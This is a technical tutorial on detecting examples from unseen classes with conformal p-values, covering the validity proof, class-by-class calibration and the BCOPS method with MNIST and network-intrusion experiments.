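# Detecting unseen classes at test time with conformal p-values

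## Testing whether an example belongs to a known class

Open-set classification is the task of assigning examples to known classes while recognising those that belong to none of them. A class is known if the developer had labelled examples of it when building the system. Examples from other, unseen classes may appear once the system is in use. For instance, a program that reads handwritten digits may be given a letter, or a program that sorts network traffic by type of attack may receive a new type. An ordinary classifier cannot flag these examples because it always returns one of the known classes.

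Conformal p-values add a "none of these" output to a classifier, with a false-alarm rate that the user picks in advance. They belong to conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that attach guaranteed error rates to the output of any predictive model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates trace its earliest forms to 1998 work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, and the "split" version, which most detectors use, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026).

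### What a softmax probability leaves out

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax. The network computes one real number $f_k(x)$, a logit, for each of the $K$ known classes, and the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f_k(x))}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}\exp(f_c(x))}.$$

The softmax denominator sums over only the known classes, so the $K$ probabilities add up to one for any input, leaving no probability for an unseen class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of −20, −28 and −29, which are each 30 lower. A high softmax probability therefore means that one known class fits much better than the other known classes, but it may still fit badly.

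*GIM* (2020) illustrates this with a network trained on three clusters of points in the plane. The network assigns points from a fourth cluster, absent from training, to class 3 with high confidence. It also gives high class probabilities in large areas with no training points.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on real data. Their network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gave its top label an average probability of 91% when the input was random noise and 92% when it was a letter from a typeface. The effect also occurs with unfamiliar inputs that are closer to the training data. They trained a text classifier on six of the eight subjects in a set of Reuters news stories, and its top probability averaged 72% on stories about the other two.

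The same experiments show that the softmax's top probabilities rank inputs usefully even where their values mislead. A random test digit got a higher top probability than a random letter 85% of the time, and the corresponding figure for the news subjects was 92%. Detectors commonly use this ranking by rejecting any input whose top probability falls below a threshold, as *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) does. However, the threshold can't be chosen by taking the probabilities at face value, because a top probability of 92% sounds safe but is the average for letters.

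### The task as a hypothesis test

Hypothesis testing is a standard statistical way to set such a threshold. A test starts from a claim, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it when the data would be surprising if the claim were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the new example comes from a known class. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, make this precise by testing whether the example comes from the same distribution as a reference data set. Rejecting the null hypothesis means flagging the example as coming from an unseen class.

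A type-I error is the rejection of a true null: the detector flags a genuine 7 as something new. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null, for instance of flagging a letter. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, carry the usual division of labour over to neural networks. The user fixes a level $\alpha$, the largest type-I error probability that is tolerable, and the designer then looks for the test with the most power at that level. (Some methods reverse the null: *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) also tests the claim that a label is new.)

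A rejection does not prove that an example belongs to an unseen class. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of test to documents, with human writing as the reference. They point out that an alert cannot establish that a machine wrote the text, because other human populations may also differ from the reference. Similarly, a flagged image may be a letter, or it may be a 7 from a scanner not represented in the reference data. The absence of a rejection supports an even weaker conclusion. Mandap and colleagues record it as insufficient evidence and do not certify the document as human.

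The test uses a nonconformity score, a function $s(x)$ that gives larger values to stranger examples. Possible scores include one minus the top softmax probability and the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example. The choice of score greatly affects the test's power but, as the proof below shows, does not affect the type-I error guarantee.

### Building the p-value

The split conformal construction has three steps.

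1. Divide the labelled examples of known classes into two parts. Train the classifier on the first part and settle the score function $s$, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Compute the score of every example in the second part, the calibration set. Call these scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$.
3. Compute the score $S_{n+1}$ of the new example and count the calibration scores that are at least as large.

The conformal p-value is

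$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n: S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1},$$

and the test rejects the null when $p\le\alpha$. Bates and colleagues let small scores count as strange and so turn the inequality round, which changes nothing of substance.

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the new example as part of its own comparison group, where it belongs if the null is true. Without the one in the numerator, an example stranger than every calibration example would get $p=0$, and the test would reject it at every level, even though known-class examples are sometimes that strange too.

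The calibration set has to be separate from the training data. The network has already fitted the training examples, so they tend to look more ordinary than new examples from the same classes. Calibrating on them would make the new examples look unusual, and the detector would raise more false alarms than the user chose to allow.

If the score is one minus the top probability, a letter to which the digit network gives a top probability of 92% scores 0.08. If 9 of 999 calibration digits score 0.08 or more, then $p=10/1000=0.01$ and the letter is unusual. If 299 of them do, then $p=300/1000=0.30$ and the letter is unremarkable. The softmax probability is the same in both cases, but the p-value changes because it depends on how many real digits score at least as high as the letter.

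### Why the rank is uniform

The guarantee assumes only that the data are exchangeable. Random variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite collection. Exchangeable variables can be dependent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Knowing one variable helps predict the other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

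Under the null hypothesis, we assume that the new example and the $n$ calibration examples are exchangeable. Since the function $s$ was fixed beforehand and is applied to every example in the same way, the $n+1$ scores are also exchangeable.

Take first the case without ties. The $n+1$ scores can fall in $(n+1)!$ different orders, and exchangeability makes every order equally likely. The new score takes the $r$-th place from the top in exactly $n!$ of these orders, since the other $n$ scores can fill the remaining places in any way. Its probability of being in place $r$ is therefore

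$$\frac{n!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A score in place $r$ has $r-1$ calibration scores above it, which gives $p=r/(n+1)$. So $p$ is uniform on the grid $1/(n+1),\,2/(n+1),\dots,1$, and for any level $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(p\le t)=\frac{\lfloor (n+1)t\rfloor}{n+1}\le t,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Equality holds when $t$ is one of the grid values. The distribution of the scores appears nowhere in this calculation. As *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) puts on record in one of its proofs, every score distribution that satisfies exchangeability and has no ties leads to the same distribution of ranks. A badly trained classifier gets the same guarantee as a good one.

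Ties do occur, for instance when a softmax rounds to exactly 1 for many digits at once. Mandap and colleagues deal with them by a neat device. Give each of the $n+1$ examples an independent random number between 0 and 1, and let the larger number win whenever two scores are equal. The examples, each now with its number, are still exchangeable, and no ties remain, so the new example's tie-broken rank $R^*$ is uniform on $1,\dots,n+1$ by the argument above. The actual p-value counts every tied calibration score against the new example, whereas $R^*$ counts only those that won the draw. Hence $(n+1)p\ge R^*$, and

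$$P(p\le t)\le P\big(R^*\le\lfloor (n+1)t\rfloor\big)\le t.$$

A p-value with this property is called super-uniform. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they reduce the test's power but never cause extra false alarms. The random numbers are used only in the proof, and the user computes $p$ without them.

The result assumes exchangeability, so it can fail if known-class examples drift after calibration. This is a reason to check null p-values on fresh data. The probability is also an average over calibration sets and new examples, so the error rate for a particular calibration set can exceed $\alpha$.

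### Nineteen calibration scores

Suppose the calibration set has 19 examples, with these scores in increasing order: 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.28, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83.

| New score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 0.61 | 3, one of them tied | 4/20 = 0.20 |
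| 0.75 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

The score of 0.61 ties with a calibration score, and breaking the tie in the other direction would give a p-value of 0.15. As the last two rows show, any score above 0.83, the largest calibration score, gives a p-value of 0.05, the smallest that 19 calibration examples can produce. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects an example exactly when its score exceeds all 19 calibration scores, which without ties happens to a known-class example with probability 1/20. A test at the 7% level rejects the same examples, because no p-value lies between 0.05 and 0.10, and a test at the 1% level never rejects.

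In general the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so rejection at level $\alpha$ requires $1/(n+1)\le\alpha$, or

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

A test needs at least 19 calibration examples to be able to reject at the 5% level, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The requirement grows quickly when several tests share one error budget. Mandap and colleagues consider twelve tests of the same document that split a 1% budget equally, so each test needs at least 1,199 calibration documents. These counts make rejection possible but don't determine how often an unseen example will get the smallest possible p-value.

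Randomisation looks like a way around the grid. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study the version

$$Q=\frac{A+(E+1)U}{n+1},$$

where $A$ is the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one, $E$ is the number equal to it, and $U$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under the null, $Q$ is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, ties included, and it can fall below the floor. The gain is smaller than it looks. With 19 calibration examples, a new example that beats them all has $Q=U/20$, and a test at 1% rejects it only if $U\le 0.2$. Even a perfect score, one that puts every unseen example above every calibration example, would catch one in five of them, and a lottery would decide which. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation can produce additional rejections but does not in general stand in for a larger calibration sample.

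### Pooled and class-by-class nulls

"Comes from a known class" can be stated as a null hypothesis in two ways. The pooled null is that the example comes from the mixture of all known classes, in the proportions in which they occur. Testing it gives one p-value, computed from a calibration set sampled at random across classes. A class-by-class null is that the example comes from one particular class, such as the digit 7, and there is one such null for each known class.

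The pooled test controls only the average error. Write $\pi_k$ for the share of class $k$ and $e_k$ for the probability of flagging an example of that class. The guarantee is

$$\sum_k \pi_k e_k\le\alpha,$$

which allows $e_k$ to be as large as $\alpha/\pi_k$. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same kind of bound for any subgroup of the data: in a group with share $\delta$, the error can reach $\alpha/\delta$.

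With two classes in proportions 95 to 5 and $\alpha=5\%$, the bound for the small class is 100%, and a plausible score can reach it. Suppose the score is the distance from the centre of the large class, and every small-class example scores higher than every large-class one. If 49 of 999 calibration examples come from the small class, a new small-class example has at most 49 calibration scores at or above its own. Its p-value is therefore at most 50/1000, and the detector flags it every time. The detector almost never flags large-class examples, so the overall false-alarm rate is about $0.95\times 0+0.05\times 1=5\%$. The pooled test thus meets its guarantee on average while rejecting an entire known class. If the small class later grows to 30% of the traffic, the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, because the new examples no longer follow the mixture from which the calibration set was drawn.

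The remedy is to calibrate each class separately. For each known class $k$, the user ranks the new example among the $n_k$ calibration examples of that class to obtain a p-value $p_k$. If the example comes from class $k$, the proof above applies within the class, so $P(p_k\le\alpha)\le\alpha$. But at test time nobody knows which class to compare the example with. To test the claim that the example comes from some known class, Haroush and colleagues reject it only when the largest class p-value is at most $\alpha$, and they show that this test is valid.

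The proof takes two lines. Suppose the example comes from class $c$. If the largest p-value is at most $\alpha$, then $p_c$ in particular is at most $\alpha$, so

$$P\big(\max_k p_k\le\alpha\big)\le P(p_c\le\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

This holds for each known class $c$, whatever the class proportions, and in the 95-to-5 example it reduces the small class's error from 100% to at most 5%. It requires no correction for the number of classes, because the rule flags an example only when every p-value is small. Rejecting when the *smallest* p-value is below $\alpha$ would not work, because a typical 3 has a very small p-value for class 7 and would be flagged. Equivalently, the labels with $p_k>\alpha$ form the conformal prediction set for the example, and the rule flags the example when that set is empty.

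Many detectors compare the example only with the class that the classifier predicts. This takes less computation, but the classifier has then used the example itself to choose the hypothesis. When the prediction is wrong, a known-class example is compared with the wrong class and may well look unusual there, so the test no longer guarantees that the rate of false flags among known-class examples stays within the nominal level. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time and a nominal level of 5%, a simple union bound on that rate is $5\%+10\%=15\%$, and the bound that Haroush and colleagues give is 14.5%, though the real rate may be much lower.

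Protecting each class separately requires more calibration data. Every class needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ calibration examples of its own, so a hundred classes at the 1% level need at least 9,900 in total. In the 95-to-5 case, a random calibration sample needs about 380 examples before it can be expected to hold the 19 from the small class that the 5% level requires. Under the largest-p-value rule, a shortage in one class can stop the detector from flagging anything. For example, a class with only ten calibration examples never yields a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. The largest p-value therefore never falls below that either, and the detector cannot flag any example at the 5% level.

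Relying on the largest class p-value also reduces the test's power. An unseen example with class p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 passes as known because one of them is large. Adding a known class can only raise the largest p-value or leave it unchanged, so for a fixed score, it never makes an unseen example easier to detect.

### Unseen classes and power

The uniformity result applies only to examples from known classes. For an unseen class, the p-values should concentrate near zero, and the power at level $\alpha$ is the share of them at or below $\alpha$. The proof doesn't guarantee this concentration, because it assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, and that assumption is false for an unseen class.

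In the extreme case, the score gives every example the same value. All calibration scores then tie with the new one, so $p=1$ always, as Mandap and colleagues note. The type-I error and the power are both zero, regardless of the number of calibration examples. A purely random score is barely better. It makes the p-values uniform for examples from both known and unseen classes, so a 5% test flags about 5% of each.

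The test's power depends on how far apart the two score distributions lie. Suppose that known-class scores follow a standard normal distribution, that unseen-class scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by $d$, and that the calibration set is very large. At the 5% level, the power is about 26% for $d=1$, 64% for $d=2$ and 91% for $d=3$. For $d=-1$, where unseen-class examples tend to score as *more* typical than known-class ones, the power is 0.4%, lower than the 5% achieved by rejecting at random. The type-I error is 5% in all four cases.

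The shift can realistically be negligible or negative when the score is derived from a classifier. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that softmax confidence fails to pick out unfamiliar data mainly because unfamiliar inputs overlap with the training data in the network's final layer. Extrapolation into empty regions contributes less. If an unseen class overlaps with a known one in that layer, any score that uses only the final layer will treat the two alike, and the unseen class will get nearly uniform p-values. More calibration examples would make the grid of possible p-values finer but would not reduce the overlap. Pearce and colleagues report that pre-trained and fine-tuned networks do reduce it, which suggests that improvements in power have to come from the representation and the score.

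It also follows that measuring a detector's power requires examples from outside the known classes. These usually come from a held-out class, which the experimenter removes from training and calibration to simulate an unseen one.

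## Held-out digits and new network attacks, tested class by class

An unseen class has no labelled examples, but the test batch may already contain unlabelled ones. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2022) uses that batch to build the nonconformity score. Its method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), first appeared in a 2019 preprint. For each example $x$, BCOPS tests every known class separately and returns the set $C(x)$ of classes whose p-value is not too small. A set with one label is an ordinary prediction, a set with several labels means the test could not rule any of them out, and an empty set means "none of these". A set is empty only when every class's p-value is small, including the true class's, so an example of any known class gets an empty set with probability at most $\alpha$.

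### A model of the test batch

Let $f_k$ be the density of class $k$, which describes how common each input is among examples of that class. Guan and Tibshirani model the density of the test batch as

$$f_{\text{test}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde\pi_k f_k(x)+\varepsilon\, e(x),$$

where $\tilde\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the batch, $\varepsilon$ is the share of unseen examples and $e$ is their density. The shares can differ from those in the training data, and $e$ can be anything. The one restriction is that each $f_k$ stays the same between training and test. Because the test calibrates each class on its own examples, its guarantee holds for any shares $\tilde\pi_k$. It lapses if a known class itself changes, and Guan and Tibshirani leave robustness to small changes of this kind to future work.

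Among all the rules that keep the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every known class, they look for the one with the smallest sets:

$$\min \int |C(x)|\,\mu(x)\,dx\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_k\big(k\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha\ \text{ for every } k.$$

The function $\mu$ sets the penalty for a superfluous label at each $x$. The problem splits into $K$ separate ones, since each class $k$ needs only a region $A_k$ of inputs for which $k$ stays in the set. Finding $A_k$ amounts to testing the null hypothesis that $x$ comes from $f_k$ against the alternative that it comes from $\mu$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test keeps the inputs with the largest ratio $f_k(x)/\mu(x)$ and rejects the fraction $\alpha$ of class $k$ with the lowest ratios. The choice of $\mu$ therefore determines what the test is good at detecting.

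### Three scores

With a constant $\mu$, the ratio reduces to $f_k(x)$, and the result is a density-level set. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, build conformal sets for neural networks this way. They use the probability of the input given the label, whereas an ordinary classifier uses the probability of the label given the input. Their classifier therefore returns the empty set, meaning "I don't know", when an object does not resemble the training examples. The weakness is that $f_k$ carries no information about the other classes. Two classes may differ clearly in only one of ten features, but a density-level set still depends on all ten.

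Setting $\mu$ to the training density $f$ gives the in-sample ratio $f_k(x)/f(x)$. This ratio is proportional to the ordinary class probability, so it separates known classes well. But like the softmax, it can be high far from all the training data.

BCOPS sets $\mu=f_{\text{test}}$. Guan and Tibshirani show that this choice minimises the expected number of wrong labels per test example. The reason is short. Label $k$ is wrong for everything in the batch that does not come from class $k$, and that part of the batch has the (unnormalised) density $f_{\text{test}}-\tilde\pi_k f_k$. Write $r=f_k/f_{\text{test}}$. Then

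$$\frac{f_k}{f_{\text{test}}-\tilde\pi_k f_k}=\frac{r}{1-\tilde\pi_k r},$$

which rises with $r$. Both ratios therefore put the examples in the same order and give the same region $A_k$, and nobody needs to know $\tilde\pi_k$ to find it.

### Learning the score from the batch

Estimating densities is hard when the inputs have many features. Estimating a ratio of two densities is often easier, because a binary classifier can do it. Given equal numbers of class-$k$ examples and batch examples, a classifier that tries to tell them apart estimates

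$$v_k(x)=\frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x)+f_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

The classifier can't succeed completely because the batch also contains class $k$. If class $k$ makes up 10% of the batch and doesn't overlap with other classes in the input space, $v_k$ is $1/(1+0.1)\approx 0.91$ in the region class $k$ occupies. It is close to zero where only unseen examples occur. A large $v_k$ means that $x$ looks typical of class $k$, so the nonconformity score is $1-v_k$.

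The algorithm has four steps.

1. Split the labelled examples at random into two folds, and do the same with the unlabelled batch.
2. Within each fold, and for each class $k$, train a classifier to separate the labelled examples of class $k$ from the unlabelled ones. This makes $2K$ classifiers.
3. To test an example $x$ from the first fold of the batch, take the class-$k$ classifier $\hat v_{k,2}$ from the second fold. Use it to score $x$ and the labelled class-$k$ examples $D_{k,1}$ of the first fold, and compute
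$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{z\in D_{k,1}:\hat v_{k,2}(z)\le \hat v_{k,2}(x)\}}{|D_{k,1}|+1}.$$
4. Collect the classes whose p-values are not too small into $C(x)$. Treat the second fold of the batch in the same way, with the roles of the folds exchanged.

In step 4, "not too small" means that the published algorithm keeps class $k$ if $p_k\ge\lfloor (n_k+1)\alpha\rfloor/(n_k+1)$, where $n_k$ is the number of calibration examples in the class. It therefore keeps a class whose p-value is exactly at the cut-off, whereas the usual rule, which rejects when $p\le\alpha$, would reject it. The difference is only one step of the p-value grid, but it matters for small classes. At the 5% level, the algorithm can reject a class with 39 calibration examples but not one with 19.

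Users can pick any classifier, but Guan and Tibshirani warn that one that outputs only labels is usually a poor choice. The reason is that it ties many examples with one another. If it assigns 10% of the class-$k$ calibration examples to the batch, every new example it assigns to the batch ties with that 10% and gets a p-value of about 0.10, so a 5% test can't reject class $k$ for any new example.

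An empty prediction set doesn't always mean that an example comes from an unseen class. Suppose that two known classes each supply half of the test batch, so there are no unseen classes, and that 3% of each class falls in a region where the two densities are equal. The ratio $f_1/f_{\text{test}}$ is 1 in that region and 2 where only class 1 occurs. The overlap therefore contains the 3% of each class with the lowest ratios, and every example in it has a p-value of about 0.03 for both classes. Such an example gets an empty set at the 5% level, even though it is only ambiguous between two known classes, whereas at the 1% level it gets both labels, which describes it better. Guan and Tibshirani acknowledge this effect and recommend a small $\alpha$.

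### Why the test data do not spoil the guarantee

The score must be settled before calibration, and BCOPS ensures this by using two folds, even though it trains the score on the test batch. When BCOPS tests an $x$ from the first fold, it uses a classifier trained only on the second. We can therefore treat the classifier as a fixed function, and the usual exchangeability argument applies to $x$ and the class-$k$ calibration examples of the first fold, whatever the second fold of the batch contained.

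The guarantee would fail if the classifier had trained on $x$ itself. A flexible classifier could memorise $x$ as a batch example and give it a low $\hat v_k$, but it could not do the same for the calibration examples, which it had not seen. Known-class examples would then look strange too often.

Guan and Tibshirani also describe a version that doesn't split the data. It provisionally adds $x$ to the labelled examples of class $k$, trains a classifier to separate this enlarged class from the rest of the batch, and ranks $x$ within the enlarged class. Because $x$ and the calibration examples now play the same role in training, exchangeability holds again. Each classifier can use all the data, but the method must train a new one for each test example and class. With six classes and 10,000 test examples, it needs 60,000 classifiers, compared with twelve for the split version, so Guan and Tibshirani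 use the split version.

The classifier's quality affects only the size of the sets. Guan and Tibshirani prove that if $\hat v_k$ converges to $v_k$, and $v_k$ is neither too steep nor too flat near the cut-off, the average number of labels per set approaches that of the ideal sets as the data grow. With many features, $\hat v_k$ usually converges only under further assumptions, such as that a logistic model is roughly correct and few features matter.

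When a single example arrives, there is no batch from which to learn $f_{\text{test}}$. The p-values remain valid with any other score, so what the user loses is power. A score learned from last week's batch would be valid for today's example as well, but it would have power mainly against the kinds of unseen example that last week's batch contained. For small batches, Guan and Tibshirani propose mixing the two densities,

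$$\mu=\frac{N}{n+N}f_{\text{test}}+\frac{n}{n+N}f,$$

with $n$ training and $N$ test examples. For a single example they propose $\mu(x)=\max(f(x),c)$ for some constant $c$. Where the training data are dense, this gives the in-sample ratio. Where they are sparse, $\mu$ is constant and the score ranks inputs by density, as a density-level set does. They present this as an idea for later work and report no experiments with it.

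### A simulation with one informative feature

Guan and Tibshirani compared the three scores on artificial data with ten features. The two known classes differ only in the first feature, which has mean 0 in class 1 and mean 3 in class 2. The unseen class differs from class 1 only in the second feature, which has mean 3 instead of 0. The training set has 500 examples of each known class, and the test batch has 500 of each of the three classes. They set the level to 5% and used a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to learn the ratios for BCOPS and for the in-sample sets.

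| Score | Unseen examples with an empty set | Known examples with exactly the right label | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Density-level | 46% | 57% | 96% | 97% |
| In-sample ratio | 20% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

Coverage, the share of examples whose prediction set includes the true label, is close to or above 95% throughout. The first column of results shows the power to detect examples from unseen classes, which Guan and Tibshirani call the outlier abstention rate. The methods differ by a factor of four on this measure.

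An unseen example gets an empty set only if the test for class 1 rejects it, and it differs from class 1 by a shift of 3 standard deviations in one feature. The best possible 5% test detects such a shift 91% of the time, so BCOPS's 84% is fairly close to the maximum. The density-level score for class 1 depends on the squared distance from the class centre, summed over all ten features. This sum averages 10 for class 1 and 19 for the unseen examples. The 5% cut-off is 18.3, so only about half of the unseen examples exceed it. The exact in-sample ratio depends only on the first feature, where unseen examples are indistinguishable from class 1, so it would flag at most 5% of them. The forest's 20% must come from its errors in learning that ratio.

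### Digits 6 to 9

To test on real images, Guan and Tibshirani trained on 10,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 5 and tested on 10,000 images of all ten digits, so 6 to 9 were the held-out classes. They ran BCOPS and the in-sample ratio with both a random forest and a logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak features, and added density-level sets for comparison.

They counted a type-I error whenever the set omitted the true digit. Both empty sets and wrong labels, such as a 3 labeled 5, count as errors, so the rate of empty sets among known digits can't be higher than the rate they plot. For all five combinations, the actual type-I error, averaged over the six known digits, did not exceed the nominal level as $\alpha$ ran from 0.01 to 0.99. The guarantee covers each digit separately, so this average is a weaker check than each digit's own error rate would be.

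On the unseen digits, where any non-empty set is an error, BCOPS with the forest did best, followed by BCOPS with logistic regression, the in-sample ratio with the forest, the in-sample ratio with logistic regression, and density-level sets. The in-sample ratio beat density-level sets here, the reverse of the simulation. Guan and Tibshirani attribute this to the features that separate the digits 0 to 5 from one another, which also help to distinguish 6 to 9. Whether such features help with unseen classes depends on the data.

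The methods ranked differently on the known digits, where an error means an extra, wrong label. The in-sample ratio with the forest did best, followed by BCOPS with the forest, the in-sample ratio with logistic regression, BCOPS with logistic regression, and density-level sets. With the same classifier, BCOPS gains power on unseen digits but separates the known ones slightly less well than the in-sample ratio does. This is expected, because the BCOPS score has to separate class $k$ from the unseen digits as well as from the other known digits.

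The experiment favours BCOPS in one respect. The test data include all ten digits, and about four in ten test images show an unseen digit, so each fold gives the classifiers roughly 2,000 unlabelled examples of what they have to detect.

### New attacks in network traffic

The second real dataset has a much smaller share of unseen examples. It comes from the 1999 KDD contest, in which participants built classifiers to tell attacks on a computer network from normal connections. UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* traces the task to a 1998 evaluation programme that MIT Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Guan and Tibshirani used a tenth of the data, with 116 features per connection. They randomly split the examples of the known classes, which are normal traffic and two types of attack, smurf and neptune, between the training and test sets. All other attacks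 appear only in the test set and make up about 3.5% of it.

BCOPS used random forests at $\alpha=0.05\%$. At a level this low, the algorithm's cut-off requires at least 3,999 calibration examples of each known class. The preprint gives the following counts for the test set.

| True class | Labelled normal | Labelled as a known attack | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48,635 | 0 | 29 |
| Smurf or neptune | 0 | 193,858 | 113 |
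| Other attacks | 171 | 1 | 8,581 |

Coverage was 99.940% for normal traffic and 99.942% for the known attacks, so the false-alarm rates were about 0.06%, slightly above the nominal 0.05%. Normal traffic produced 29 false alarms, compared with the 24 expected at the nominal rate. The guarantee holds only on average, and this difference is well within chance.

Of the 8,753 new attacks, 8,581 (98.0%) got an empty set. The text of both the preprint and the journal article gives 97.3% and puts the test set at about 180,000 connections, but the counts add up to 251,388. The counts are probably right, because they reproduce the coverage figures exactly and 8,753 is 3.5% of their total, which matches the share given in the text.

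An ordinary random forest, trained on the same known classes, correctly labelled 99.999% of the known-class connections as normal or attack. But it could only assign new attacks to known classes, and it labelled more than half of them normal. The preprint's figures imply that it let through about 4,680 new attacks, against 171 for BCOPS. According to Guan and Tibshirani, the entrants in the original contest also did much worse on new types of attack.

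BCOPS could learn from about 4,400 unlabelled new attacks in each fold of the batch. The result therefore applies to searching a large log after the attacks have happened thousands of times. It doesn't show how the method would treat the first connection of a new attack. The 98% also pools all the new attack types, so BCOPS could fail to flag any connection of a rare type without changing the rate much.

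### Estimating power without labelled outliers

In practice nobody knows which test examples are unseen, so nobody can compute the 98%. Guan and Tibshirani estimate it by subtraction. Suppose that $N_\emptyset$ of the $N$ test examples get an empty set. Some of these are false alarms, and class $k$ contributes about $N\tilde\pi_k\gamma_k$ of them, where $\gamma_k$ is the probability that an example of class $k$ gets an empty set. The rest must be unseen examples. Dividing by the total number of unseen examples gives the estimated power,

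$$\hat\gamma=\frac{N_\emptyset-\sum_k N\hat\pi_k\hat\gamma_k}{N\left(1-\sum_k\hat\pi_k\right)}.$$

The labelled examples supply $\hat\gamma_k$: run them through BCOPS with the classifiers from the other fold and count the empty sets.

The class shares $\hat\pi_k$ are harder to get. Suppose there is a region $S_l$ for each known class $l$ into which unseen examples never fall. Only known classes then contribute to the part of the batch inside $S_l$, so

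$$P_{\text{test}}(S_l)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde\pi_k P_k(S_l),\qquad l=1,\dots,K.$$

The left-hand side comes from the batch and every $P_k(S_l)$ comes from the labelled examples, leaving $K$ linear equations in $K$ unknown shares. To find $S_l$, Guan and Tibshirani use a classifier to compute the log-ratio $\log(f_l/f_{\text{test}})$ and take the values most common within class $l$. By default, they leave out the least typical 20% of the class.

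The estimate depends on the assumption that unseen examples fall outside these regions. Suppose a batch of 1,000 contains 700 examples from one known class and 300 unseen examples, and the region $S$ contains 80% of the known class. If the assumption holds, 560 batch examples fall in $S$, and the estimated known share is $0.56/0.8=70\%$, the correct value. If 10% of the unseen examples also fall in $S$, the count rises to 590, the estimated known share rises to 73.75%, and the estimated number of unseen examples drops from 300 to 262.5.

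The distorted shares make the estimated power too high. If the test flags 5% of the known examples and 60% of the unseen ones, it returns $35+180=215$ empty sets. The correct shares give $(215-35)/300=60\%$, and the distorted ones give $(215-36.9)/262.5\approx 68\%$. This happens because the method counts the unseen examples that look most like the known class as members of it, and the detector is most likely to miss those examples. In the journal article, Guan and Tibshirani derive the bias for any number of classes. The bias vanishes only when the assumption holds or the batch has no unseen examples, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled data alone which case applies.

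The estimates nevertheless did well where Guan and Tibshirani could check them. On MNIST, they matched the actual rates reasonably closely with both classifiers. On the network data, Guan and Tibshirani used the estimate to choose $\alpha$ = 0.05%, the smallest level at which the estimated abstention rate reaches 95%. The actual rate, calculated from the counts, was 98.0%. (Both versions of the paper call this the largest such level, but it has to be the smallest, because raising $\alpha$ only removes labels and so can only add empty sets.) The coverage guarantee does not strictly apply when $\alpha$ is chosen this way, because it requires a level fixed in advance, but the effect is probably slight with classes this large.

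The same quantities give an estimate of the false labelling rate, the expected share of examples from unseen classes among those that get a label. In the network data, 172 of the 242,665 labelled connections (0.07%) were new attacks. A user who cares mainly about the purity of the labelled data can raise $\alpha$ until the estimated rate falls below a target such as 10%.

### Larger problems and imperfect labels

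*Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (2023), which introduces a later method that also learns from the unlabelled batch, says that BCOPS detects unseen classes better than methods that ignore the test data. But it notes that BCOPS needs a large test set and uses the labelled examples inefficiently, because half go to training each classifier and half to calibration.

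The number of classifiers and the amount of labelled data required both grow with the number of classes. A problem with 1,000 known classes requires 2,000 classifiers, and each class must have enough labelled examples to fill both halves. Wang and Qiao studied this setting in a 2023 paper on set-valued classification and out-of-distribution detection for many classes. *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites that paper together with their later work on deep networks and on online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and the only feedback is whether the chosen labels were right.

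BCOPS also assumes the training labels are correct. If some calibration examples labelled 3 are really 5s, a new 3 is not exchangeable with them, and the proof of validity fails. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) tests this weakness by adding noise to the training labels in some of Guan and Tibshirani's datasets and measuring coverage and the abstention rate on unseen examples.

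## One calibration set used for many test examples

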